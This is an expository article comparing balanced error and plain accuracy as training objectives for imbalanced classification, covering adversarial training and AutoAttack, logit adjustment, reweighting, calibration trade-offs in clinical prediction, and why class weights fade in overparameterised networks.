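# Balanced error and plain accuracy as training objectives for imbalanced classification, with and without adversarial attack

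## Plain error, balanced error and error under attack

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. It might label a scan "tumour" or "no tumour", a card payment "fraud" or "legitimate", or a photograph as one of several thousand species. Classification is imbalanced when some classes appear far more often than others, as in all these examples. Developers usually train and grade classifiers by how often they are right overall. On imbalanced data, a classifier can score well this way while misclassifying nearly every member of a rare class. Balanced error, which averages the error rates of the classes, is a common alternative.

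A separate line of research concerns attackers who alter inputs slightly to make a classifier fail. Class imbalance and adversarial attacks occur together when someone has a reason to disguise a member of a rare class, such as a fraudulent payment or malware. A small number of papers have studied the two problems together since about 2021.

### Counting by example and counting by class

In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 medical tests come from patients who have the disease. The class prior, or the share of examples in a class, is 1% for the positive class and 99% for the negative class. One classifier returns "negative" for everybody. Another, a mediocre screening test, catches 80 of the 100 sick patients and raises a false alarm on 495 of the 9,900 healthy ones.

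| | Sick, labelled positive | Sick, labelled negative | Healthy, labelled positive | Healthy, labelled negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "negative" | 0 | 100 | 0 | 9,900 |
| Screening test | 80 | 20 | 495 | 9,405 |

Plain error is the share of all examples that the classifier gets wrong. The constant classifier gets 100 out of 10,000 wrong, or 1%. The screening test gets 515 wrong, or 5.15%, so by this measure the useless constant classifier is about five times better. Balanced error is the average of the error rates within each class. The constant classifier is wrong on 100% of the sick and 0% of the healthy, so its balanced error is 50%. The screening test is wrong on 20% of the sick and 5% of the healthy, so its balanced error is 12.5%.

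In general, let there be $K$ classes, let $\pi_c$ be the prior of class $c$, and let $e_c$ be the error rate within that class. Then

$$\text{plain error} = \sum_{c=1}^{K} \pi_c\, e_c, \qquad \text{balanced error} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} e_c .$$

The error rates $e_c$ are the same in both formulas and only the weights differ. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2021), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, use the balanced form as their target because a predictor that always picks the majority label gets a low plain error. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, describe drawing a class uniformly at random and then drawing an example from that class. Balanced error is the ordinary error rate on examples drawn this way.

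Plain error and balanced error coincide when all priors are equal. A two-class classifier that predicts only one label cannot have a balanced error below one half, whatever the priors, as *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) points out. With $K$ classes, a constant classifier is right on one class and wrong on all the others, so its balanced error is $(K-1)/K$, or 90% for ten classes.

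How far apart can the two errors be? Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, give an identity for attacked classifiers whose algebra holds for any set of class error rates. With class 1 as the largest class,

$$\text{balanced error} - \text{plain error} = \sum_{c=2}^{K}\Big(\frac{1}{K}-\pi_c\Big)\,(e_c - e_1).$$

For the constant classifier, the gap is (0.5 − 0.01) × (1 − 0) = 0.49, because its plain error is 1% and its balanced error is 50%. For the screening test, it is 0.49 × 0.15, or 7.35 percentage points. A large gap therefore needs both unequal priors and unequal error rates. If a classifier has the same error rate in every class, its plain and balanced errors are equal.

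The weights also imply how costly each kind of mistake is. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) derives both measures as special cases of expected cost. Plain error gives every mistake the same cost, while balanced error sets the cost of a mistake to the inverse of the true class's frequency. In the medical example, one missed patient then has the same cost as 99 false alarms. That ratio comes from the class prior rather than from any judgment about patients, and whether it is sensible depends on the application.

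Balanced error reliably penalizes classifiers that simply favour one class. Image segmentation, where every pixel is an example to label "target" or "background", has the same imbalance when the target is small. *From Formulas to Protocols* (2026) explains that labelling most pixels as background keeps the false-alarm rate low but raises the miss rate, and that marking too much as target does the reverse. Both strategies therefore increase balanced error, which averages the two rates.

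Gradient-based training cannot minimise either error directly. A network scores each class and predicts the one with the highest score, so a tiny change to its parameters usually changes no predictions and leaves the error the same. Training therefore needs a smoother quantity, usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. In practice, "training for plain accuracy" means minimising cross-entropy averaged over the training examples, which weights each class in proportion to its prior.

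### Errors under attack

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a classifier get it wrong. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ limits the size of this change. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) start from an input that the classifier labels correctly, fix a distance metric and $\varepsilon$, and let the attacker choose any valid input within distance $\varepsilon$ of the original.

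The distance is usually measured in one of two norms, and a budget can only be interpreted once the norm is known. The $\ell_\infty$ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single coordinate, and the $\ell_2$ norm is its Euclidean length. CIFAR-10, for example, is a standard collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which gives 3,072 coordinates. A common $\ell_\infty$ budget is 8/255, which lets the attacker move every value up or down by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A common $\ell_2$ budget for the same images is 0.5, with colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The attacker could use all of that on one value, shifting it by half its range, or spread it evenly and move every value by a little over 2 steps on the 0 to 255 scale.

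Robust error is the share of examples that the classifier gets wrong after some change within the budget. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, write it in the same prior-weighted form as plain error. Let $r_c$ be the probability that an example of class $c$ has at least one perturbation $\delta$ with $\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$ for which the classifier's output is not $c$. Then

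$$\text{robust error} = \sum_{c=1}^{K} \pi_c\, r_c, \qquad \text{balanced robust error} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} r_c .$$

Robust error equals plain error when the attacker's budget is zero. With any larger budget it is at least as high, because the attacker can always leave the input unchanged. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) calls the difference between robust and plain error "boundary risk", which is the share of examples that the classifier gets right but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for an attacker to push them over.

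Balanced robust error is the newest of the four measures. In *TAET*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) noted that earlier work on long-tailed classifiers under attack had mostly reported traditional accuracy, and proposed "balanced robustness", which is one minus balanced robust error. Zhang and colleagues arrive at the same quantity through theory, as robust error on a distribution in which every class has prior $1/K$.

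A constant classifier cannot be attacked. Its output does not depend on its input, so its robust error equals its plain error at every budget. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) mentions this in a footnote, as an example of a classifier that is robust without being accurate. But when 99% of cases are negative, the constant classifier is 99% accurate as well. Suppose an attacker can raise the screening test's miss rate from 20% to 60% and its false-alarm rate from 5% to 15% (again invented figures):

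| | Plain error | Balanced error | Robust error | Balanced robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "negative" | 1% | 50% | 1% | 50% |
| Screening test | 5.15% | 12.5% | 15.45% | 37.5% |

The screening test's plain error is five times the constant classifier's without an attacker and fifteen times with one. Its balanced error is still lower under attack, but the gap shrinks from 37.5 percentage points to 12.5.

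A stronger attack could eliminate that lead. Without an attacker, a two-class classifier never needs to have a balanced error above 50%, because swapping its two answers would turn 60% into 40%. Swapping does not fix robust error, because the attacker can push an input near the boundary across it whichever label each side has. Both a classifier and its swapped version can therefore do worse than a constant classifier.

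### Adversarial training, PGD and AutoAttack

The standard defence is adversarial training, which means training on inputs perturbed to maximise the current model's loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set it out as a minimisation over a maximisation. With $\theta$ for the network's parameters and $L$ for the loss, usually cross-entropy, the problem is

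$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation represents the attacker, who finds the perturbation of $x$ that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimisation represents the defender, who chooses parameters that keep this worst-case loss low. Training alternates between the two. At each step, the algorithm holds the network fixed while it computes a perturbation for every image in the current batch, then updates the parameters by gradient descent on the perturbed images. If the worst-case loss were close to zero on every example, no attack within the budget could succeed.

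The outer average in standard adversarial training is still over examples, so each class counts in proportion to its prior, as in ordinary training. On imbalanced data, standard adversarial training therefore targets robust error rather than balanced robust error.

For a deep network nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly, so an algorithm has to approximate it. The usual choice is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from the original image or a random point within the budget and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. It then takes a small step that increases the loss and, if the step has left the permitted region, moves back to the nearest point inside. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm one step is

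$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the move back inside. Researchers typically run 5 to 10 steps during training and 20 or more when testing. A single full-sized step is an older and weaker attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image, the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that attacks using only gradients would not find anything much worse. That conjecture was reasonable for the networks they tested, but in general PGD can miss harmful perturbations. A successful attack does prove that one exists, so the error rate under PGD is a lower bound on robust error.

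Croce and Hein traced many of the bad searches to a fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. When a network gives the correct class a probability very near 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy is almost zero. Rounding can make it exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to move in. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing its decisions.

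AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an example as an error if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss that does not change when the scores are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients, so vanishing gradients do not affect it.

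Croce and Hein ran the AutoAttack ensemble on 49 published deterministic models. For all but one, they found a lower robust accuracy (one minus robust error) than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, whereas that of a rival defence fell from a reported 31.4% to zero. AutoAttack still gives only a lower bound on robust error, but usually a much tighter one than PGD alone.

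### CIFAR-10-LT

Most experiments on imbalance under attack use a thinned version of CIFAR-10. The original has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes. In *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019) removed training images so that the classes shrink exponentially, each a constant fraction of the size of the one before. Researchers call these long-tailed versions CIFAR-10-LT and measure their severity by the imbalance ratio, the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. Cui and colleagues made versions with ratios of 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200.

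At a ratio of 50, the classes have roughly 5,000, 3,240, 2,100, 1,360, 880, 570, 370, 240, 150 and 100 images. Classes with many training examples, such as airplanes, are called head classes, and those with few, such as trucks, are called tail classes. The total falls from 50,000 images to about 14,000, so a network trained on CIFAR-10-LT has less data to learn from as well as imbalanced classes. Ratios this large also occur in real datasets. The skin-lesion images that Wang and colleagues use have a ratio of about 59, and iNaturalist 2018, a collection of wildlife photographs covering 8,142 classes, has a ratio of 500.

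Cui and colleagues did not alter the test set, which has equal numbers of examples in every class, so plain error on it equals balanced error. With ordinary cross-entropy, a network trained on the full training set had an error of 6.61%. The error was 13.61% at an imbalance ratio of 10, 29.64% at 100 and 34.32% at 200.

In *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested networks under attack, with an imbalance ratio of 50 and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. An ordinarily trained network had a clean accuracy (accuracy on unperturbed images) of 77.16%, but its accuracy fell to zero under 20 steps of PGD, below the 10% achieved by always predicting the same class. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy to 62.33% and raised accuracy under attack to 29.30% against PGD and 28.15% against AutoAttack, so the balanced robust error was still at least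 71.85%.

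## When balanced error is the right target, and the rule that minimises it

To minimise plain error, a classifier should give each input its most probable class. Minimising balanced error requires a different rule, which sometimes means choosing a class that is probably wrong.

Suppose the 10,000 patients of the earlier example, 100 of them sick, take a blood test. One reading turns up in 400 patients, 20 sick and 380 healthy, so a patient with this reading has a 5% chance of being sick. Statisticians call this probability of a class given the input the posterior. Labelling all 400 patients "negative" makes the fewest mistakes, with 20 misses. Labelling them "positive" would instead produce 380 false alarms and raise plain error by 3.6 percentage points.

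The ranking of the two choices reverses under balanced error. The 20 sick patients are 20% of all the sick, while the 380 healthy ones are only 3.8% of all the healthy. Labelling the group "positive" therefore lowers the miss rate by 20 percentage points and raises the false-alarm rate by 3.8, so the average of the two falls by about 8.

The general rule follows from the same comparison. Write $\hat y(x)$ for the class that the classifier chooses on input $x$. The accuracy within class $c$ is the total probability, among members of $c$, of the inputs that the classifier assigns to $c$. Averaging over the $K$ classes gives

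$$\text{balanced error} = 1-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\;\sum_{x:\,\hat y(x)=c} P(x\mid c) \;=\; 1-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{x} P\big(x\mid \hat y(x)\big),$$

with an integral in place of the sum if the inputs are continuous. Each input contributes one term, the probability of $x$ under the chosen class. The error is therefore smallest when the classifier always picks the class with the largest $P(x\mid y)$. By Bayes' rule, $P(x\mid y) = P(y\mid x)\,P(x)/\pi_y$, and $P(x)$ is the same for every class, so

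$$\arg\max_y P(x\mid y) \;=\; \arg\max_y \frac{P(y\mid x)}{\pi_y}.$$

With two classes and a prior $p$ for the positive class, this means answering "positive" whenever the posterior probability of that class exceeds $p$. In the blood test example, the reading raises the probability of disease from 1% to 5%, a ratio of 5, and lowers the probability of health from 99% to 95%, a ratio of 0.96. The answer is therefore "positive", even though the patient is 95% likely to be healthy.

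Menon and colleagues point out that the best classifier for balanced error stays the same when the class priors change, as long as $P(x\mid y)$ stays fixed. More generally, Singh and Khim (2021), in *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy*, derive the optimal classifier for any two-class measure that depends only on the counts of true and false positives and negatives.

### The costs behind the rule

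The implied cost ratio between misses and false alarms takes one line to derive. Let $e_+$ be the miss rate and $e_-$ the false-alarm rate, and let a miss cost $C$ times as much as a false alarm. The average cost per patient is $C\,p\,e_+ + (1-p)\,e_-$. Setting $C=(1-p)/p$ turns this into

$$(1-p)\,(e_+ + e_-) \;=\; 2(1-p)\times\text{balanced error}.$$

The factor $2(1-p)$ is the same for every classifier, so the classifier that minimises the cost also minimises balanced error. At a prior of 1%, $C$ is 99.

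If a missed positive counts $C$ times as much as a false positive, predicting positive gives the lower expected loss when the posterior probability of the positive class exceeds $1/(1+C)$. The threshold is 50% when $C = 1$ and 1% when $C = 99$, which is again the prior.

### Three routes to the same classifier

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, ordinary cross-entropy training produces the true posteriors. The difference between the "sick" and "healthy" scores is then the log-odds of disease. For the blood-test reading this is $\ln(0.05/0.95) = -2.944$, so the uncorrected classifier predicts "negative". The prior log-odds are $\ln(0.01/0.99) = -4.595$. Developers can correct for the prior at three points.

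In *threshold adjustment*, the developer leaves training unchanged and subtracts each class's log prior from its score afterwards. The difference becomes $-2.944+4.595 = 1.651$, which is above zero, so the answer changes to "positive". Lowering the threshold on the predicted probability from 50% to 1% has the same effect.

*Reweighting* multiplies each example's loss by a factor proportional to $1/\pi_y$, here 99 for a sick patient and 1 for a healthy one. The 20 sick patients with this reading then have a total weight of 1,980, and the 380 healthy ones have a total weight of 380. The model learns a probability of 1,980/2,360, or 84%, whose log-odds are again 1.651. Resampling changes the data instead. If the developer randomly discards healthy patients until 100 remain, about 3.8 of them will have this reading, and the probability of being sick is again 20/23.8, or 84%.

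*Logit adjustment in the loss* adds each class's log prior to its score during training, but not when the classifier is used. Cross-entropy pushes the adjusted difference towards the true log-odds of $-2.944$, so the network's own score difference must settle at 1.651, since $1.651-4.595=-2.944$. Balanced softmax adds the log class count. The count is the prior times the size of the training set, so the two methods differ only by a constant added to every score.

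| Route | "Sick" score minus "healthy" score | Probability from the model's own scores | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −2.944 | 5% | negative |
| Threshold adjustment | 1.651 after the shift | 5% before the shift | positive |
| Reweighting or resampling | 1.651 | 84% | positive |
| Logit adjustment in the loss | 1.651 | 84% | positive |

Reweighting and logit adjustment are special cases of one family of losses. Each loss in the family uses positive constants $\delta_y$, weights each example by $\delta_y/\pi_y$, and adds $\log\delta_y$ to each score. Menon and colleagues prove that any choice of these constants leads to the best classifier for balanced error. Setting every $\delta_y$ to 1 gives pure reweighting, and setting $\delta_y=\pi_y$ gives pure logit adjustment. Intermediate choices use each method for part of the correction.

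Applying the full correction twice is a mistake. If a developer trains with the logit-adjusted loss and then subtracts the log prior again, the threshold on the true posterior falls from 1% to about 0.01%. The classifier would flag a patient whose risk is a tenth of the population average.

All this holds for ideal models. Trained networks can fit their training data so closely that the class weights hardly matter, and the methods then give different results.

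### Consistency

A training loss is consistent for balanced error if minimising the loss also minimises balanced error, given unlimited data and an unrestricted model. Some popular losses lack even this modest guarantee.

For two classes, Menon, Narasimhan and colleagues (2013) proved in *On the Statistical Consistency of Algorithms for Binary Classification under Class Imbalance* that two simple methods are consistent for balanced error under mild conditions on the data. One applies a threshold chosen from the data to estimated class probabilities, and the other minimises a loss that weights the two classes equally. The 2021 paper on logit adjustment gives an exact condition for consistency in a family of two-class losses with weights and margins. The margins that Cao and colleagues proposed in 2019 do not meet this condition, and neither does full reweighting combined with full logit adjustment.

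The logit-adjusted loss multiplies the log prior by a scale, $\tau$, which developers often tune. Cortes, Mohri and Zhong proved in *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (December 2025) that the loss is consistent for balanced error only when $\tau=1$. This follows from the derivation above, because at scale $\tau$ the ideal network picks the class with the largest $P(y\mid x)/\pi_y^{\tau}$. With a 1% prior, a scale of one half puts the threshold at about 9%, so the patient with a 5% risk is again classified as negative. A scale of 2 lowers it to 0.01%, the same threshold as the double correction.

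Tuning the scale can still be useful. The family of losses above includes scales other than 1 if each example is also weighted by $\pi_y^{\tau-1}$. When a developer adjusts scores after training, such a scale can also compensate for a network whose probabilities are too extreme or not extreme enough, and Menon and colleagues recommend it for that purpose.

Real models are restricted, and Cortes and colleagues show that a restricted model trained with the logit-adjusted loss can miss the best boundary for balanced error even at $\tau=1$. In their counterexample, one class has a prior of 1/8 and each input has two coordinates. The first, $x_1$, is uniform between 0 and 1. The second, $x_2$, is normal with standard deviation $x_1$, and its mean is $x_1$ for one class and $-x_1$ for the other. The best boundary for balanced error is the line $x_2=0$, which a linear model can represent. But the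 log of the ratio between the two class densities is $2x_2/x_1$, which is not linear. A linear model with weights of bounded size therefore cannot match the probabilities that minimise the logit-adjusted loss, and the line that fits best is tilted. Class-weighted cross-entropy treats the two classes symmetrically, so minimising it gives the correct line, $x_2=0$.

Cortes and colleagues also bound the excess balanced error when training stops short of the minimum. Suppose the training loss is $t$ above its lowest possible value, the model family is rich enough to reach that value, and $\pi_{\min}$ is the smallest prior. The excess, summed over the classes rather than averaged, is at most $\sqrt{2t}/\pi_{\min}$ for the logit-adjusted loss and $\sqrt{2t}/\sqrt{\pi_{\min}}$ for class-weighted cross-entropy. If the rarest class has a prior of 1%, the multipliers of $\sqrt{2t}$ are 100 and 10.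 These are worst-case limits, and class weights also increase $t$, so the bounds do not show which loss works better. In the paper's image experiments, logit adjustment beat plain class weighting in every setting.

*Sharp error bounds for imbalanced classification* (2023) derives upper bounds on balanced error that remain valid as the prior of the rare class approaches zero. This offers some reassurance that guarantees can still be useful when the rare class is very small.

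### Equal concern and shifting priors

Balanced error is a natural target when a class's frequency is a poor guide to its importance. The number of photographs of a species in iNaturalist depends partly on how common the species is and how often people photograph it. If a developer wants the classifier to recognise an obscure beetle as reliably as a garden robin, averaging error rates over species is the right way to grade it. Cortes and colleagues claim more broadly that the balanced loss promotes fairness between demographic groups. That follows only where the classes are the groups or closely match them, because balanced error weights every class equally, regardless of which groups the people in it belong to.

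Giving classes equal weight does not ensure equal error rates. A ten-class model with an error rate of 5% on nine classes and 95% on the tenth has a balanced error of only 14%. Its worst-class error, the highest error rate of any class, is 95%. Such gaps can occur even when classes are equally common. Wu (2023), in *Rethinking Class Imbalance in Machine Learning*, considers two equally common classes with normal distributions, one more spread out than the other. The linear classifier with the lowest plain error, which here is also the lowest balanced error, still has a higher error rate on the spread-out class. Worst-class error is therefore the more suitable measure when every class must meet a minimum standard.

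Balanced error also suits cases where the class priors in deployment are unknown. If the share of positives there is $q$, plain error will be $q\,e_+ + (1-q)\,e_-$. If the expected value of $q$ is one half, the expected plain error equals the balanced error. A more cautious developer could prepare for the worst possible $q$ by minimising worst-class error, since plain error is highest when every example comes from the harder class.

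A developer who knows the new prior can do better by using it directly. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) describes how to swap the training prior for any other, by dividing each predicted probability by the old prior and multiplying by the new one. Suppose the blood test moves to a specialist clinic where 10% of patients have the disease. For the same reading, the odds of disease rise elevenfold and the posterior rises from 5% to 37%. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best answer is still "negative", whereas the rule that minimises balanced error would give "positive" in both places.

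Both the swap and the claim that balanced error does not depend on priors assume that $P(x\mid y)$ is the same in training and deployment, as *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) stresses. A new variant of the disease with different symptoms would break that assumption, and so would an attacker who alters the inputs. The model's outputs must also reflect the training prior. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2023) studied training images that each came with several candidate labels, only one of them correct. Early in training, the network's outputs did not yet reflect the class imbalance, so correcting for the true prior pushed them too far towards the rare classes.

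### Wrong costs and low precision

The main argument against balanced error is that it weights mistakes by how rare each class is rather than by how much harm they do. If the prevalence of the disease falls from 1% to 0.1%, a miss goes from counting as much as 99 false alarms to counting as much as 999, although the disease is no more dangerous to a patient who has it. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues argue in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022) that clinical considerations should set the decision threshold. A doctor who treats everyone with a risk above 10%, for instance, accepts up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one.

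Under that 9-to-1 ratio, labelling the 400 patients "negative" does 20 × 9 = 180 units of harm, and labelling them "positive" does 380. Minimising balanced error means labelling them "positive", which does more than twice as much harm. If all mistakes are equally harmful, plain error is the right target however rare the positives are. *Balancing the Scales* (2025), which develops theory for learning from imbalanced data, keeps plain error as its target.

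A classifier with low balanced error can also have very low precision, the share of positive answers that are correct. Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test is wrong on 10% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. Among 100,000 people, the test flags 90 of the 100 sick and 9,990 of the 99,900 healthy. Its precision is 90/10,080, or about 0.9%, which means 111 false alarms for every case it finds. Its balanced error is 10%. If half the population were sick, its balanced error would still be 10%, but its precision would be 90%.

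A classifier with low precision can still be useful. A positive result here raises the risk from 0.1% to 0.9%, which may justify a cheap follow-up. A second test with the same error rates and independent mistakes would raise precision to 7.5%. But if each alarm leads straight to surgery or a frozen bank account, a precision of 0.9% is probably too low, and this problem can't be seen from balanced error alone.

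F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, depends on prevalence. Recall is the share of positives that the classifier finds. The same test has an F1 of 1.8% when 1 in 1,000 cases is positive and 90% when half are, so F1 scores are hard to compare between populations. F1 also implies a trade-off between misses and false alarms, which may reflect how much each error matters no better than balanced error does.

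AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model scores a random positive above a random negative. It does not depend on the prior, so it can be high when precision is very low, as Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) warn in *Tipping the Balance*. It does not depend on the threshold either, so it cannot help in choosing one. AUC is useful for checking whether a correction has improved the model's ranking of cases or only moved the threshold.

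### Calibration and the replies

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 5% of the patients to whom it gives a 5% risk are sick. Reweighting, resampling and logit adjustment in the loss all remove calibration by design. In the blood-test example, the resulting model gives an 84% risk to patients of whom 5% are sick. Labelling these patients as sick is right for balanced error, but a doctor who reads the 84% as their actual risk will greatly overestimate it.

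van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured the damage in logistic regression. Their data came from 3,369 premenopausal women who had surgery for a tumour in or near an ovary, 20% of them malignant. They compared uncorrected training with random undersampling, random oversampling (which duplicates rare examples) and SMOTE (which creates artificial ones by interpolating between neighbours). AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 throughout. Without correction and with a threshold of 50%, the models caught about 30% of malignant tumours and cleared 96% of benign ones. Balancing the data, or simply lowering the threshold to the prior of 19.2%, brought both rates to around 70–78%.

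Correcting for the imbalance made the predicted risks too high. The calibration intercept, measured on the log-odds scale, is zero when predicted risks are right on average and negative when they are too high. It was 0.06 for ordinary logistic regression without correction and between −1.32 and −1.50 with correction. The theory above predicts nearly this shift, since balancing 518 malignant cases against 2,177 benign ones should raise the log-odds by ln(2,177/518), or 1.44. In simulations with 1% positives, the predicted shift is 4.60, and the median intercepts were −4.5 or lower. At treatment thresholds of 30% or more, the inflated risks in the tumour data would have led to so much overtreatment that using the balanced models was worse than treating nobody.

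Andersen and colleagues repeated the comparison on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, with several kinds of model. AUC fell by 0.002 with oversampling, 0.004 with undersampling and 0.01 with SMOTE. The Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, worsened by 0.029 to 0.080. Developers of such methods have rarely checked whether they make the predicted probabilities worse. The review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) found that none of the 71 empirical studies it collected reported a calibration measure.

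One reply is that the objection concerns how developers pursue balanced error, not the target itself. Threshold adjustment reaches the same decisions without changing the probabilities. The shift in probabilities from reweighting or logit adjustment can also be reversed in principle, since dividing the model's odds by 99 turns 84% back into 5%. In van den Goorbergh and colleagues' simulations, refitting just the intercept on the original data brought its median back to between −0.07 and 0.03. But the review cites simulations with machine-learning models by Carriero and colleagues (2025) in which recalibration could not always repair the damage.

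Liu (2026) partly defends balancing in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, based on five public datasets and two kinds of tree ensemble. Expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, was 0.052 without correction, 0.058 with class weights, 0.061 with SMOTE and 0.186 with undersampling. Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve to held-out data, cut the error after SMOTE to 0.021, lower than with no correction. The analytic prior correction did not work for SMOTE, because interpolated examples change $P(x\mid y)$ as well as the prior.

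The low figure for class weights is weaker evidence than it looks, because F1 at the 50% threshold also barely changed, from 0.530 to 0.533. This suggests that the weights changed few decisions and so could do little harm. On the most imbalanced dataset, with a ratio of 70, undersampling raised the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this to the tiny training set of about 50 examples, but the control experiment also used a balanced sample of that size, so it cannot separate the effect of too little data from the effect of the wrong prior.

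Van den Goorbergh and colleagues argue that balancing followed by recalibration is worthwhile only if balancing improves the ranking of patients. Neither their simulations nor the ten clinical datasets showed such an improvement. In Liu's experiments, SMOTE raised average AUC from 0.850 to 0.867, but it fell to 0.848 after Platt scaling.

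## Reweighting and threshold adjustment in neural networks without an attacker

Class weights, threshold adjustment and logit adjustment in the loss all lead an ideal model to the same classifier. This result assumes unlimited data, so the training set contains both sick and healthy patients with the same blood-test reading, and the model has to trade off errors on one group against errors on the other. A large neural network trained on a few thousand images rarely has to make this trade-off, because it usually has enough parameters to classify every training image correctly. Once it does, the three methods are no longer equivalent, and class weighting, the most familiar of them, can lose nearly all its effect.

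### Class weights fade as training continues

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each. They weighted the classes in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256 and tracked the share of test images labelled "dog". Early in training, this share depended strongly on the weights. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from an unweighted one.

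The networks also tended to agree on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. Each of the 17 models was a majority vote over nine runs, which slightly raises the first figure. Even so, changing the weights seems to have affected the labels no more than changing the random start.

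The effect of the weights faded slowly. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. With extreme weights, its predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, so many people who use class weights stop training while the weights still have some effect.

The main experiment used equal numbers of cat and dog images, so it tested the effect of weights in general, not whether they correct for imbalance. In another test, the researchers removed images from one class and reduced the weight of the other by the same factor. Removing images shifted the predictions towards the larger class, and reweighting did not shift them back. The researchers suggested discarding examples of the common class instead, if the dataset is large enough.

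### Why a perfect fit cancels the weights

A toy example shows the mechanism. Suppose every input is a point on a line, with 99 common examples at position 0 and one rare example at position 1. A linear classifier gives an input $x$ the score $R(x-b)$ and predicts the rare class when the score is positive. The boundary is at $b$, and $R$ is the steepness of the score. A correctly classified example at distance $m$ from the boundary has a cross-entropy of about $e^{-Rm}$, so with weight $w$ on the rare example the total loss is roughly

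$$w\,e^{-R(1-b)} + 99\,e^{-Rb}.$$

Any $b$ between 0 and 1 classifies everything correctly, and from there a larger $R$ always lowers the loss. Gradient descent therefore keeps increasing $R$. For a given $R$, the best boundary is

$$b = \frac12 + \frac{\ln(99/w)}{2R}.$$

Full class weighting sets $w=99$. Logit adjustment in the loss multiplies the rare example's term by 99 and divides each common example's term by 99, which has the same effect as $w=99^2$.

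| Steepness $R$ | Boundary, no correction | Boundary, class weights | Boundary, logit adjustment in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 0.502 | 0.500 | 0.498 |

All three boundaries end up halfway between the classes, at the maximum-margin boundary. A class's margin is the distance from the boundary to that class's nearest training example. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved more generally that for linear classifiers on separable data (data that some linear boundary classifies perfectly), class weights change how fast gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin boundary but not where it ends up. Their bound on the remaining distance shrinks in proportion to $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps, so halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps, for example from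 a thousand to a million. This is consistent with the slow fading that Byrd and Lipton saw.

The table also suggests why logit adjustment can beat class weights in a network that has trained for a limited time. At a steepness of 10, class weights only bring the boundary back to the middle, while logit adjustment moves it past the middle and leaves more room around the rare class. The rare class needs that room because a handful of training examples shows less of a class's variety than thousands do.

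Anything that stops $R$ from growing preserves some of the effect of the weights. Early stopping and L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, both do this. In the cat and dog networks, an L2 penalty of 0.001 restored part of the effect. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not, since it doesn't limit the size of the parameters. Byrd and Lipton found it unsatisfactory that the effect of a class weight depends on a seemingly unrelated setting such as the L2 penalty. Batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal activations, also preserved some of the effect, but they had no firm explanation.

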